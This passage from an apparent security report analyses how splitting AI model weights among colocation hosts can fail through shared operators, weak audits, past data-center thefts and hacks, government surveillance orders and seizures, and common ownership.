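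In *The Justice Department in its press release allowed the SEC to hide*, Jain's lawyer, Davis (2026), called the case a contract dispute that the government had turned into a crime. He said that no data was lost, that the SEC inspected the building before awarding the contract, and that it renewed the contract every year for six years. But according to court papers cited in Data Center Dynamics' *IT firm boss charged with fraud*, SEC staff on their visits couldn't see the infrastructure that might have made them suspicious.

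On either account, a federal regulator used the building for years without finding out whether its certificate was real. It could have contacted the certifying body directly. Someone holding a share of the weights would have learned little about the technicians even from a genuine Tier rating, which mainly concerns whether power and cooling keep running when equipment fails.

The largest recent scandal over compliance reports involves Delve, an American startup that sells software for preparing them. In March 2026 an anonymous author, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company fabricated evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that simply signed them. The alleged fabrications include notes of board meetings that never took place, according to *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* (2026) by Shnider, an executive at the assessment firm Coalfire. Delve denies wrongdoing.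 It says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document and that all 259 Type II reports listed no security incidents. The similar wording is weak evidence, since honest SOC 2 reports also reuse a lot of standard text, though shared grammatical mistakes are harder to excuse. The significance of having no incidents depends on what counts as one. If each company had a 5% chance of a reportable incident, the odds of none among 259 would be about 1 in 590,000, but at 1% they would be about 1 in 14. The most damaging allegation is that the auditors' conclusions were written before clients had described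 their companies, which couldn't happen in a genuine audit.

The allegations are unproven and concern the preparation of startups' reports, not colocation operators. Clients including the AI coding company Lovable have nevertheless announced moves to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. For split weights, the case matters mostly when smaller hosts hold the shards. A young neocloud that needs a SOC 2 report quickly to win customers is likely to buy this kind of service, while a large operator is more likely to use an established accounting firm. IANS Research warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be liable.

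A developer can guard against the crudest frauds by confirming the accounting firm's licence and asking for its latest peer review, in which another firm inspects its work. A conflict of interest remains because the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor.

### What honest audits achieve

Operators and auditors have a good case for these reports, as long as nobody treats them as proof that theft is impossible. Many routes into a cage depend on carelessness, such as a former employee's badge that still works or a cleaner's card that opens too many doors, and audits are suited to finding these. The sample that had a 42% chance of catching at least one of four forgotten badges has about an 80% chance over three annual audits if the same problem recurs each year. Staff are also more likely to record approvals if they know someone will ask for the records.

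An auditor can also ask to see the personnel department's list of former staff and to test how the operator approves badges for its own technicians. A share holder, as a tenant, can obtain records about its own cage but can't do either of these. The auditor also has no stake in any particular tenant.

Separate inspections by every tenant would be expensive, and possibly less secure because each one would bring more strangers into the halls. If each of Equinix's customers inspected just one site a year, sites would average about 38 inspections each, and many customers would want to visit several. One shared audit avoids these repeated visits and gives small tenants access to evidence they couldn't negotiate alone.

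For an ordinary tenant that keeps a complete copy of its data in one cage, the shared report is a perfectly sensible document.

### Public supervision

Governments have begun to supervise colocation operators directly, mainly because an outage at one can disrupt many services at once. The EU has gone furthest in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets the three European financial supervisors designate technology companies as critical to the financial sector. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced their first list, published on 18 November 2025.

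The 19 critical ICT third-party providers listed under DORA include Equinix (EMEA) B.V., which RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* classes under data centers and colocation. PwC Legal lists InterXion HeadQuarters B.V. as well, part of the European operator that Digital Realty bought in 2020. The list also includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, so it covers several likely holders of weight shares and two colocation operators they might have in common.

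Supervisors can request information from these companies, inspect their premises and make recommendations. They can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months, on a company that withholds information or obstructs an inspection. They focus on whether banks and insurers could keep operating if a provider failed, so they have little reason to ask which technicians can enter two particular cages.

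The way DORA's supervisors chose the companies is more useful to an AI developer than their inspections. They relied partly on registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, including important subcontractors. Those registers can show that two apparently separate suppliers depend on the same company. AI developers have no equivalent, but a developer could require each share holder to keep a similar register of its operators, landlords and maintenance contractors.

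Britain is close to supervising data centers but had not finished legislating by late November 2026. The government designated them critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (House of Commons Library, *Data centres*, 2026), but the designation didn't create security rules. In March 2026 the British government's policy paper *Data centres* still described a sector with no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience. Ten operators took 80% of the sector's revenue, according to the same paper.

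The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change this. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee data centers with at least one megawatt of IT load, or ten megawatts if a company uses the data center only for its own purposes. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill would also cover foreign operators that provide the service in the UK. Ofcom could enter premises, interview staff and fine operators that fail to comply. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill becomes law, the data-center duties will need secondary legislation to take effect.

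Operators would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours, follow up within 72, and notify the customers it had probably harmed. This could help share holders who use the same operator, because it would have to warn both of them. But the government's outline focuses on the operator's own systems and the continuity of its service, and a technician who copies a disk disrupts neither. A broader category covers other incidents with a significant impact in the UK. It might include the theft of a leading model's weights, but might not include the theft of one share. The developer, who isn't the operator's customer, would depend on the share holders to pass the warning on.

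In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC, Miller complains that most businesses check their suppliers only once a year, with a questionnaire. This would be a poor check on a company holding a share of the model weights, because the company could move its servers to another operator's building the week after answering.

Singapore's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. The bill introduces licences that cover physical security and recovery from fires and power cuts. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need a licence, and that the regulator can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore.

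A public regulator could get a list of the staff who can enter two particular tenants' cages more easily than a developer could. Ofcom's planned powers to request information and interview staff look broad enough for it to ask an operator for such a list. But Ofcom would first need to know that the two tenants hold shares of the same model, which developers and share holders have good reason to keep secret.

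## What do past thefts and break-ins at colocation operators show?

Outsiders carried out most of the known thefts from colocation operators, and they usually took hardware, probably to sell it. Insiders rarely appear in the public cases, though they may have helped some of the outsiders. The more worrying pattern for a developer with split weights is that a single failure often exposed several tenants, and in one case about 2,000.

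### Men in police uniforms

At about 9 p.m. on 6 December 2007, men dressed as police officers told staff at a Verizon Business data center in King's Cross, London, that they had come about people on the roof. They tied up the staff and took motherboards and possibly other equipment, according to The Register's *Police launch hunt for bogus bobbies* (2007).

Terry Ellis, who led the raid, later told Sky News that the building had guards on patrol, an airlock at the entrance, card and biometric readers, turnstiles, cameras and panic alarms (interview reprinted in Seaside Radio's *Ex-convict reveals how he pulled off Ocean's Eleven-style £5m Verizon heist*, 2022). Once the staff believed the uniforms were genuine, none of these barriers stopped the raiders, because the staff could let people through them.

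The gang disconnected the cameras, and an outside security company noticed and phoned reception. Ellis says he answered, blamed a computer fault and promised to have the cameras working again within 25 minutes. The company was the one check that the robbers didn't control, and it failed because it relied on whoever answered the phone at reception. If an organization holding a share of the weights has its own cameras, the people monitoring them should call the organization's staff or the police instead of reception.

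Ellis and another man, Denis Carr, pleaded guilty. According to Camden New Journal's *Jail for robbers who donned police uniforms to raid firms* (2009), the gang had nine members and stole equipment worth £2.5 million. The other seven were still at large when the court sentenced Ellis and Carr. Police had caught Ellis after he dropped a forged police identity card with his own photo on it at a later robbery that brought in £800.

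It is still unclear how many tenants lost equipment. The day after the raid, a reader who worked for an investment bank blamed it for major network outages, according to The Register's *Data centre looted in multimillion pound overnight heist* (2007). Information Age's *Thieves strike London data centre* reported that no tenant had admitted being affected. A source at JPMorgan, a customer of Verizon Business, told ZDNet that the bank had lost no service or data. Foot (2020) wrote in *I spent 16 years in prison and I have to tell you* that the gang looted more than 100 rooms, which would be a remarkable number for a raid of about an hour.

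The New York Times Magazine retold the story in 2026 with a different motive. In the excerpt posted on SoylentNews as *How a Gang of Thieves Pulled Off a Multimillion-Dollar Data Center Heist*, Ellis claims that American bankers were behind the job. He says they wanted about 80 servers that held evidence of wrongdoing in mortgage lending, so he brought four computer technicians to disconnect the machines without destroying the data. If this is true, the London raid was a targeted theft of data from a colocation hall.

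Pixel Envy's *Stories Told About Data Centres* gives good reasons to doubt this account. Most of the criminal details seem to come from Ellis, who admits that he can't prove the motive and never saw what was on the servers. Police at the time reported stolen motherboards and processors, but anyone after files, including a share of a model's weights, would want the disks. The magazine describes whole servers, though, so the early reports may have been imprecise. Resale is the likelier motive, especially since thieves were targeting other London sites in the same period. A break-in at a Cable & Wireless site in Watford was the fifth equipment theft from a London-area colocation center since October 2006, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Another UK Colo Theft Hobbles*.

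### A power saw in Chicago

Two months before the London raid, at least two masked intruders cut through a reinforced wall at a Chicago colocation center run by C I Host. They attacked the night manager and stole equipment belonging to the company and its customers, according to a C I Host letter quoted by Data Center Knowledge. The manager was working alone, and the robbers held him for two hours, according to *Data center robbery leads to new thinking on security* (Thibodeau, 2008). Miner (2007) reported that they took about 20 high-end servers. Police valued the stolen equipment at $15,000, but Miner put its value in the tens of thousands.

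Goodin (2007) talked to angry customers and reported in *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)* that a break-in at C I Host's Chicago facility was at least the fourth there in two years. Several of the customers said the company took days to admit it, according to a Slashdot post by mariushm, *Datacenter Robbed for the Fourth Time in Two Years*.

C I Host's lawyer said the thieves probably knew the building's layout, the company's operations and the technology (Miller, 2007, *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion*). A former employee or a customer could have known these things, as could a gang that had already broken in three times. The company offered to replace the stolen servers, which would help a customer with backups but would not protect the data on the stolen machines.

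In the robbery, one crew took several customers' machines in one visit. Suppose a hall has 500 servers, and two of them each hold one share of a model's weights, belonging to different share holders. Thieves who take 20 servers at random have a 4% chance of getting a particular share and about a 1 in 660 chance of getting both. Over four such thefts, with the owners restoring the same shares to new machines each time, the chance of losing both would rise to about 2%. To combine the shares, a single buyer would also have to end up with both machines and know what they were.

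Servers that run large AI models are among the most expensive machines in a data hall, so a gang interested only in resale would have a good reason to start with the share holders' racks.

### Logins for two thousand customers

In February 2023, Bloomberg reported that hackers had obtained emails and passwords for the customer-support websites of two of Asia's largest data-center operators, GDS in Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) in Singapore. *Hackers Scored Corporate Giants’ Logins for Data Centers* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) reports that about 2,000 customers were affected. The findings came from Resecurity, a cybersecurity company that says it infiltrated the hacking group.

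The hackers had stolen logins for Alibaba, Amazon, Huawei and Microsoft, among others. These four are rival cloud companies, any of which might hold a share of a model's weights. The hackers had logged into the accounts of at least five customers, including China's main platform for trading foreign exchange and debt, according to Resecurity. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear what, if anything, they did with the other logins.

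The logins were also cheap, with an asking price of less than $90 per customer. The hackers allegedly had access for more than a year before they offered the data on hacking forums for $175,000, and they later gave it away, according to CPO Magazine.

Nobody has reported that the hackers used a stolen login to order a technician into a customer's cage, and not every login would have had permission to do so. SC Media reported that, besides data from the portals, the hackers took data from remote-management systems and the credentials of people who managed the data centers, which might let a hacker get in without a customer's login.

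The colocation operator GDS said hackers had breached a customer-support website in 2021. STT GDC, the other operator, said it had found no evidence that its portal was compromised and no loss of data, and that its support systems held no critical business data. Yet more than 1,000 people at STT GDC had their logins stolen, according to Proteus-Cyber's *Singapore data centre says no data loss discovered after report on hackers* (2023). STT GDC's statement and the theft of the logins could both be true if the hackers got them from somewhere else, such as customers' own computers.

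The campaign may also have spread to a third operator. Resecurity said it had collected logins to a different data center's customer portal, Data Center Dynamics reported. The logins belonged to IT staff at an American organisation that was a customer of one of the two Asian operators. If the hackers got from one operator to the next through a shared customer, putting two share holders with different operators would not by itself keep one group of hackers away from both. Resecurity couldn't link the attackers to any known state-backed group.

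### Salt Typhoon and Digital Realty

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese state-backed hacking group known for breaking into telecommunications companies. *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center* (Nextgov/FCW, June 2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that American agencies considered Digital Realty and the internet provider Comcast likely victims. According to Rankiteo's *Comcast*, an automated summary of the reporting, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, made the assessment of Digital Realty.

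Comcast said it had found no evidence that the group had affected its corporate network. Digital Realty did not respond to repeated requests for comment, according to Route Fifty's *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center* (2025), and CISA said it doesn't comment on individual organisations.

The assessment that Digital Realty is a likely victim does not confirm a breach, and no agency has publicly named the company. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners published an advisory about Chinese state hackers whose activity overlaps with Salt Typhoon's. The advisory described how the hackers modified routers to keep long-term access, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that it did not identify the companies they had broken into.

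The consequences for tenants would depend on which systems the hackers reached, which is unclear from the reporting. Access to Digital Realty's routers would reveal little about the weights as long as the share holders encrypt their links. Its customer records could show which buildings and cages two share holders rent. Access to its badge system would be the most serious, because the hackers could then give an accomplice a working badge. Digital Realty's tenants include Oracle, IBM and Meta, so a breach of the badge system could expose several plausible share holders.

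### Rival carriers, a bankrupt customer and stolen trucks

A theft in May 2004 is a clear example of one physical security failure hurting several competitors. Thieves stole three network cards from a Verizon telephone exchange in Midtown Manhattan, where competing carriers also kept equipment. According to eWeek's *Verizons Spring Break-In* (2004), a handful of Verizon's competitors lost network service, some for an entire business day. The carriers had good reason to want independence from Verizon and from one another, but their equipment was on the same floor. eWeek's first report on the theft noted that competitors shared space in hundreds of similar buildings across the country.

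Three days before the London raid, a former colocation customer in Denmark stole machines that creditors had seized from it in liquidation, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Verizon Colo Theft in Denmark* (2007). The machines were in Verizon Business's space inside a data center run by the telecommunications company Telia, and neither company stopped the theft. The former customer presumably still had a badge or knew the staff.

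More recently, criminals have been stealing data-center equipment before it reaches the building. *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (Tom's Hardware) reports that thieves have taken more than $100 million of computing and related gear in transit since June 2026. It also reports that $38 million of gear disappeared in a single incident in Reno this year. The Reno theft was worth roughly seven times the court's valuation of the London raid. In Illinois, sheriff's investigators recovered $1.3 million of data-center equipment in June, Fortune (2026) reported.

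New servers on a truck don't yet contain a share of the weights, but a share holder's machines may travel the same roads, with their disks inside, when they leave for repair. The thieves break into freight companies' accounts to find valuable shipments, and Tom's Hardware quotes a supply-chain security executive as saying that the gangs have penetrated the ranks of drivers and warehouse operators. Gangs that can recruit a warehouse worker could presumably recruit a data-center technician.

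### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who acted | What failed | Tenants exposed | How it came to light | What is disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, New York, 2004 | Burglars | Security of a shared floor | A handful of rival carriers | Carriers lost service | How the burglars got in |
| Verizon, Denmark, 2007 | Former customer | Entry control | One former customer's seized equipment | Danish press, then Verizon | Whether the customer still had a badge |
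| C I Host, Chicago, 2007 | Masked robbers | Outer wall, one worker on shift | Several | Letter to customers, press | Whether the robbers had inside knowledge |
| Verizon, London, 2007 | Robbers in police uniforms | Staff admitted them | Unknown, banks among the tenants | Police arrived within minutes of their leaving | The motive, the value and the effect on banks |
| GDS and STT GDC, reported 2023 | Unidentified hackers | GDS's support website, unclear at STT GDC | About 2,000 | Resecurity infiltrated the group | STT GDC denies a breach of its portal |
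| Digital Realty, reported 2025 | Salt Typhoon, if the assessment is right | Unknown | Unknown | Unnamed sources spoke to reporters | Whether it happened at all |

Remote break-ins can affect the most tenants. A burglar has to get into each cage separately, but a hacker who copies an operator's customer logins gets those of many tenants at once. Cages and locks would not have prevented the login theft at GDS.

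The cases give weaker support to the main worry about a common operator, which is that one of its technicians steals from two tenants. None of the people known to have stolen equipment in these cases worked for the operator. Ellis believes the inside information he received came from someone senior, and C I Host suspected its robbers knew the business, but neither has shown who helped. In *Physical security*, an Uptime Institute report, Heslin and Lawrence (2019) mention court cases over damage by trusted people inside data centers but don't name any. They add that operators can't simply screen out trusted people with bad intentions.

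The cases show that a common operator can fail several competing tenants at once. In New York and in Chicago, a single theft affected several tenants, and the stolen logins belonged to companies that compete fiercely. A thief of split weights would have to read data from two tenants' servers, and none of the published accounts establishes that anyone did this. The London raid might have come close if Ellis's story is true, but even then the files would have belonged to the bankers.

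Most of the barriers that failed were ordinary. A guard trusted a uniform, and a lone worker couldn't stop two attackers. Hardware encryption would not have prevented any of the robberies, but would have made the disks nearly useless to anyone who wanted the data.

### How often do people break in?

The best available figures come from a 2017 Uptime Institute survey, which asked about 50 members about physical security incidents over the previous five years. They reported ten attempts to get into the site and two successful intrusions, plus four attempted and two successful breaches of infrastructure outside the building. Heslin and Lawrence estimate that about a third of data centers had some kind of incident, which assumes that few members reported more than one.

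Two successful intrusions among 50 members in five years is a rate of 0.8% per member per year. With so few events, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.7%, even if the members were typical of the industry. Intrusions also don't always involve theft. The operators Heslin and Lawrence interviewed mostly described breaches of policy, and at one site local residents were climbing the fence to take a shortcut.

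The survey's average is a poor guide to any one building. C I Host's Chicago site had at least four forced entries in two years, while all 50 surveyed members together had half as many successful intrusions in five years. Two share holders in a building like that face a much higher risk than the survey suggests, so a developer should ask about the history of the specific buildings its share holders use.

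Heslin and Lawrence also found no outage caused by malicious action in the Uptime Institute's collection of abnormal incidents, which covers nearly 20 years. They take this as a sign that deliberate attacks on data centers are rare. But the collection is clearly incomplete, because the New York theft cut off several carriers and Verizon admitted a service interruption after the London raid. More importantly for split weights, copying a disk doesn't cause an outage, so even a complete list of outages wouldn't include it.

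### Thefts that nobody notices

Nearly all the physical thefts above were discovered because something was missing or somebody was hurt. Copying a share removes nothing and hurts no one, so the operator might have nothing to report.

A 2025 case shows how hard tampering can be to notice. The security firm Group-IB found that hackers had connected a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, to a bank's network to reach the system that controls its cash machines. According to Slashdot, Group-IB did not disclose where the equipment was or how the device got there, so the case may have nothing to do with colocation. The device communicated through the bank's monitoring server, which left traffic for investigators to find, but a copied disk would send no such traffic.

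Victims may also choose not to look for a breach. Outside lawyers for two major American telecommunications companies told incident-response staff not to search for signs of Salt Typhoon, a source told Defense One (2025). The source didn't name the companies, and nothing suggests that Digital Realty was one of them. But how much a company's statement that it found no evidence of a breach can be trusted depends on how thoroughly it searched.

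Operators also have a commercial reason to keep thefts quiet. In the New York Times Magazine, Nathaniel Rich argues that admitting a weakness would invite more attacks and scare off customers. Pixel Envy objects that this treats a lack of evidence as support for the story, and the objection is right about any particular theft. We would expect silence whether thefts are rare or common but hidden.

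A lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no quiet thefts have happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each quiet theft has a 1 in 50 chance of becoming public. If 20 had happened, there would still be a 67% chance that the public had heard of none. With 100 thefts, the chance would be 13%. A long period without reports would therefore count against very frequent theft but would not rule out a dozen or two.

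The absence of any known theft of weight shares is even weaker evidence. Splitting a model's weights between hosts is mostly a proposal, so thieves have had few shares to steal, if any. The complete weights of a leading model have also only recently become valuable enough to attract attackers who would collect two shares.

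## Can a government or an owner reach several tenants through one operator?

A government can reach several tenants through one operator by ordering the operator to help or by sending agents to remove machines from the building. An owner can do so by choosing the people who run the building and control its doors. Using a different operator for each share holder protects against a clumsy raid and makes a hostile owner's job harder, but it does little against a government with authority over both operators.

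The clearest example of a government trying to compel a data center comes from the United States and concerns foreign-intelligence communications, not model weights. Congress responded by making access to equipment, which colocation operators have, enough to create a duty to assist.

### How access to equipment became enough

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. Under the procedure described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence gave a special court a certification describing how they would choose targets and handle what they collected. If the court approved, they could pick targets for up to a year without its approval for each one, and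 could send directives to the companies whose help they needed.

One company fought a directive to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary", according to a summary by Georgetown Law. The government could compel only an "electronic communication service provider". The company argued that it wasn't one for some of the services in question, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. In 2022 the court agreed and modified the directive. The government appealed, and a review court upheld the ruling in 2023, according to *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order*, a notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

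The company's name and business are redacted in the published opinions. The New York Times identified it as a data center for cloud computing, according to *RISAA's Surveillance Expansion*, a critique by the Brennan Center. The Brennan Center is a legal policy institute that campaigns to limit Section 702.

At the time, the definition covered phone carriers, email and similar services, public storage and computing services, and any other "communication service provider" with access to communications in transit or in storage. ZwillGen is the law firm of Marc Zwillinger, who advised the court in the case. Its *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024) concludes that the rulings excluded companies that could reach the equipment but had no direct access to the communications on it. Colocation operators are in roughly the same position.

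In December 2023 the House intelligence committee proposed a bill to overturn the rulings. ZwillGen warned that it would reach colocation providers, among many others, and the House dropped it without a vote. Congress passed a revised version in April 2024. It expanded the definition of provider to include any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, according to the U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States*. It also added "custodian" to the officers, employees and agents who themselves count as providers.

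The new category excludes any business that serves primarily as a public accommodation (such as a hotel), a dwelling, a community facility or a food service establishment. A colocation operator is none of these, so on a plain reading the definition covers an operator whose meet-me room carries tenants' traffic and the technician who works there.

### Two readings of the same words

Critics think the definition covers almost everyone. The Brennan Center notes that most businesses provide some service and have a telephone or Wi-Fi router, and that the exclusions don't cover barber shops, dentists' offices or commercial landlords. ZwillGen's list of who could be covered includes data centers, delivery staff, cleaning contractors and utility companies. Goitein (2026), who directs the Brennan Center's work on national security, told Congress that the government could now compel a "dizzying range"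 of companies.

The Justice Department (2024) called the change a technical amendment, "narrowly tailored" to a gap that the court had identified. According to a statement in the Congressional Record (2024), Congress intended the definition to cover only the type of company in the court case, and the government wanted help from an "extremely small" number of such companies. The Justice Department also promised Congress in writing to use the definition that way. Other defenders argue that a directive still makes sense only if the company can obtain foreigners' communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*.

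The Brennan Center plausibly explains the mismatch between the broad wording and the narrow purpose by suggesting that officials drafted the language widely to hide what type of company had won the case. In May 2024 a group of organisations asked the Attorney General and the intelligence director to disclose the type of company, in a letter that the Brennan Center (2024) published.

The officials' assurances may well be sincere, but they aren't in the statute, and a later administration could rely on the words Congress enacted. The choice between the broad and narrow readings matters a great deal to a dentist but less to a colocation operator, because even the narrow reading is about data centers, if The New York Times was right. But a data center for cloud computing is not necessarily a colocation building, and nothing public shows that a colocation operator has received such a directive.

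### What a directive could collect

The 2024 change affects who has to help the agencies but doesn't change whom they may target. They may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. They also may not intentionally collect a communication when they know that the sender and all the recipients are in the country. Messages between two share holders inside one building in Virginia therefore seem to be off limits, and a share stored on a disk isn't a message. Prompts that a foreign user sends to the model are much closer to what Section 702 is for.

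The risk to the shares is indirect. Suppose the agencies want a foreign tenant's traffic, and the operator lets them attach equipment to a cable in its meet-me room. The Brennan Center warns that a provider could have to give access to everything on its equipment and trust the agencies to keep only their targets' communications. If a developer were delivering shares to both hosts over the same cable, they would also pass through the government's equipment, although neither host was a target. Encrypted links would protect the shares from this tap, as from any other in the room.

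A tenant holding a share of the weights would have little say in this process. The company that receives a directive can challenge it in court, as the unnamed company did, but its tenants presumably wouldn't know about the directive. The law also protects companies that comply from lawsuits, so a tenant couldn't rely on its contract to recover damages. A promise such as Equinix's, that it does not access data on customers' equipment, describes how the operator behaves when it has a choice.

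### Section 702 after its lapse

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House rejected a short extension, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. But collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to lawmakers and congressional aides, the court approved another year of it in March, and existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire. The court can still hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply, and a company that complies is still protected from lawsuits.

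The lapse has made little practical difference so far. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that it had caused no substantial decline in the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

The Brennan Center calculates that collection can run until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Congress had not renewed the law when that article was published on 4 December. Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, but as of 18 November negotiators hadn't decided whether to include it. The House voted in April to extend the law to 2029, but in June the Senate refused, 52 to 47, to take up that bill. A separate Senate bill would narrow the definition of a provider, which might release colocation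 operators from any duty they now have.

The government could still reach operators if Congress did nothing, but a judge would then have to consider each target. The government would generally have to use FISA's older procedure, in which it shows the court probable cause that a particular target is a foreign power or its agent. Since 1978, orders under that procedure have also been able to require help from a landlord or a custodian.

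### When agents take the racks

A seizure is less selective than a directive and can take the machines of other tenants. In April 2009 FBI agents raided Core IP Networks, a hosting and colocation company in Dallas, during an investigation into alleged fraud against phone companies. Core IP's chief executive said that about 50 businesses lost access to their email and data. One of them, which ran software for car dealers, sued for the return of its servers. A federal judge refused, and the FBI offered the business copies of its data instead.

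Two years later, agents took three enclosures of equipment from a data center in Reston, Virginia, where the Swiss hosting company DigitalOne rented space. DigitalOne's chief executive said the FBI was interested in one of his clients but had taken servers used by dozens. Sites with no apparent connection to the investigation went offline, including the bookmarking service Pinboard. None of DigitalOne's staff were there, and the chief executive said the building's operator told them about the raid about three hours after it began.

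Suppose two share holders each have one cabinet in a shared cage of 20, and agents come for a third tenant's cabinet and take two others at random. The chance that they take both shares is 1 in 171, and the chance that they take at least one is about 20%. If they clear the whole cage, they get both. If the share holders used different operators, it would take two separate raids to lose both shares this way.

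A seizure also gives share holders some protection that a quiet theft doesn't, because the owners soon notice that the machines are gone. If the disks are encrypted and the keys are elsewhere, the agents would also have to compel the share holder to supply the keys. Unencrypted disks are less protected, since investigators normally copy what they seize and may keep the copies after returning the machines.

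### One interception at two hosts

In October 2023 the administrators of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, investigated a warning about an expired certificate, the digital document that proves a server's identity. Their own certificates were valid. They found that someone had placed a device in the path of their traffic at two hosting companies in Germany, the German company Hetzner and the American company Linode. The device presented its own certificates for the service, decrypted users' connections and passed them on. The administrators confirmed about 90 days of interception and suspected up to six months.

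The administrators thought German authorities had probably ordered both companies to cooperate, and that the main alternative was a break-in at both. Neither the companies nor the authorities have publicly confirmed an order. Hetzner runs its own data centers, so the two hosts are unlikely to have shared a landlord. If the administrators were right, a single government reached one customer's traffic at two unrelated companies, and using a second operator cannot prevent that.

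The interception worked because an automated service will issue a certificate to anyone who appears to control a domain's traffic. Share holders can avoid this weakness because they are few and know each other in advance. They can exchange keys when they set up the link and refuse any other keys. An interceptor would then have to get into the servers.

### Who owns the operator

Australia's Defence Department rented space in Sydney from Global Switch, a London-based operator. In December 2016 a group of Chinese investors bought 49% of Global Switch's parent company for £2.4 billion. The department announced the following year that it would move its data out by 2020, at a cost of up to A$200 million, but the move took years longer than planned. There was no public evidence that the investors had accessed any of the department's data.

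A minority stake in an operator may come with board seats, though not with access to the cages. The board appoints the managers who choose the head of security and the administrators of the badge system. An owner who wanted a share of the split weights would need several people to cooperate, and each could refuse or tell someone. But an owner can also spend several years getting cooperative people into these jobs. An owner is therefore a more serious threat than a technician to shares that stay on the same machines for a long time.

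NPSA treats ownership as a separate risk and advises data-center customers to consider who owns the operator and which country's laws apply to that owner. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 gives this concern some basis, because it requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. American owners also have legal duties to their own government, as the Section 702 episode shows. A developer therefore has to decide which governments it is worried about before it can tell whether an owner is a problem.

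Operators that look independent can also share an owner. CoreWeave has used CyrusOne, and Lambda has used Aligned, so a developer who split its weights between the two neoclouds might think it had two separate operators. The investment firms KKR and Global Infrastructure Partners bought CyrusOne in 2022. In October 2025 a group that included Global Infrastructure Partners and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, agreed to buy Aligned. A common investor is far less dangerous than a common technician because it has no staff in either building, but it may influence how both operators are managed.

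A takeover can turn two operators into one without any server moving. When Digital Realty bought Interxion in 2020, two holders of weight shares, one hosted by each company, would have ended up with the same operator. A developer that checks ownership only when choosing hosts would miss this change.

### Two operators under one government

A second operator helps most when the person or agency seeking the shares needs someone's cooperation. An official acting without legal authority, for example, has to find two companies willing to comply quietly. If each operator had a 20% chance of challenging an improper demand in court, and the two decided independently, the chance of at least one challenge would be 36%.

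Using two operators gives little protection against a lawful order, because neither can simply refuse and sending a second order takes the government little extra effort. The government might not need the operators at all, since it could order the share holders to produce their shares. The share holders have the passwords as well as the machines, so they are more useful to a government than an operator's technician, who has only physical access.

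| Who wants the shares | One common operator | Two operators in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest technician | May reach both cages alone | Needs a partner at the other operator |
| Agents seizing a neighbour's racks | One raid can take both shares | Two raids would have to go wrong |
| Hostile owner | Controls one company that houses both | Needs influence over both companies |
| Official without legal authority | One company has to agree | Both companies have to agree |
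| Government with a valid order | One order | Two orders, or orders to the share holders |

If the developer is under the same government as the hosts, the last row hardly matters, because that government can probably compel the developer too, and the developer has the complete weights. The row matters when the developer is beyond the government's reach but the hosts holding the shares are not, for instance when an American company runs its model on two hosts in a country that wants the model for itself. Using two rival operators in that country would then protect the weights from thieves but not from the state.

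Placing the shares in different countries may not keep them out of one government's reach, because jurisdiction depends on more than where the building is. The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, requires cloud and communications companies subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. If Amazon held one share in Frankfurt and Microsoft held the other in Tokyo, a US court could order both companies to produce them, even if separate operators owned the buildings.

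## How can share holders be made independent of a common operator?

A developer can make share holders largely independent by placing the shares so that no single company, owner or government can reach enough of them to rebuild the weights. Where some overlap remains, technical measures help mainly by forcing a thief to take all the shares within a short time. A developer can also guard the whole model at one site instead of splitting it, which may well be the better choice if it controls a suitable building.

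### The placement rule

A k-of-n split requires that no single actor can reach k share holders. An actor can be a colocation operator, an investor that controls several operators, a government, or a guarding company that works in several buildings.

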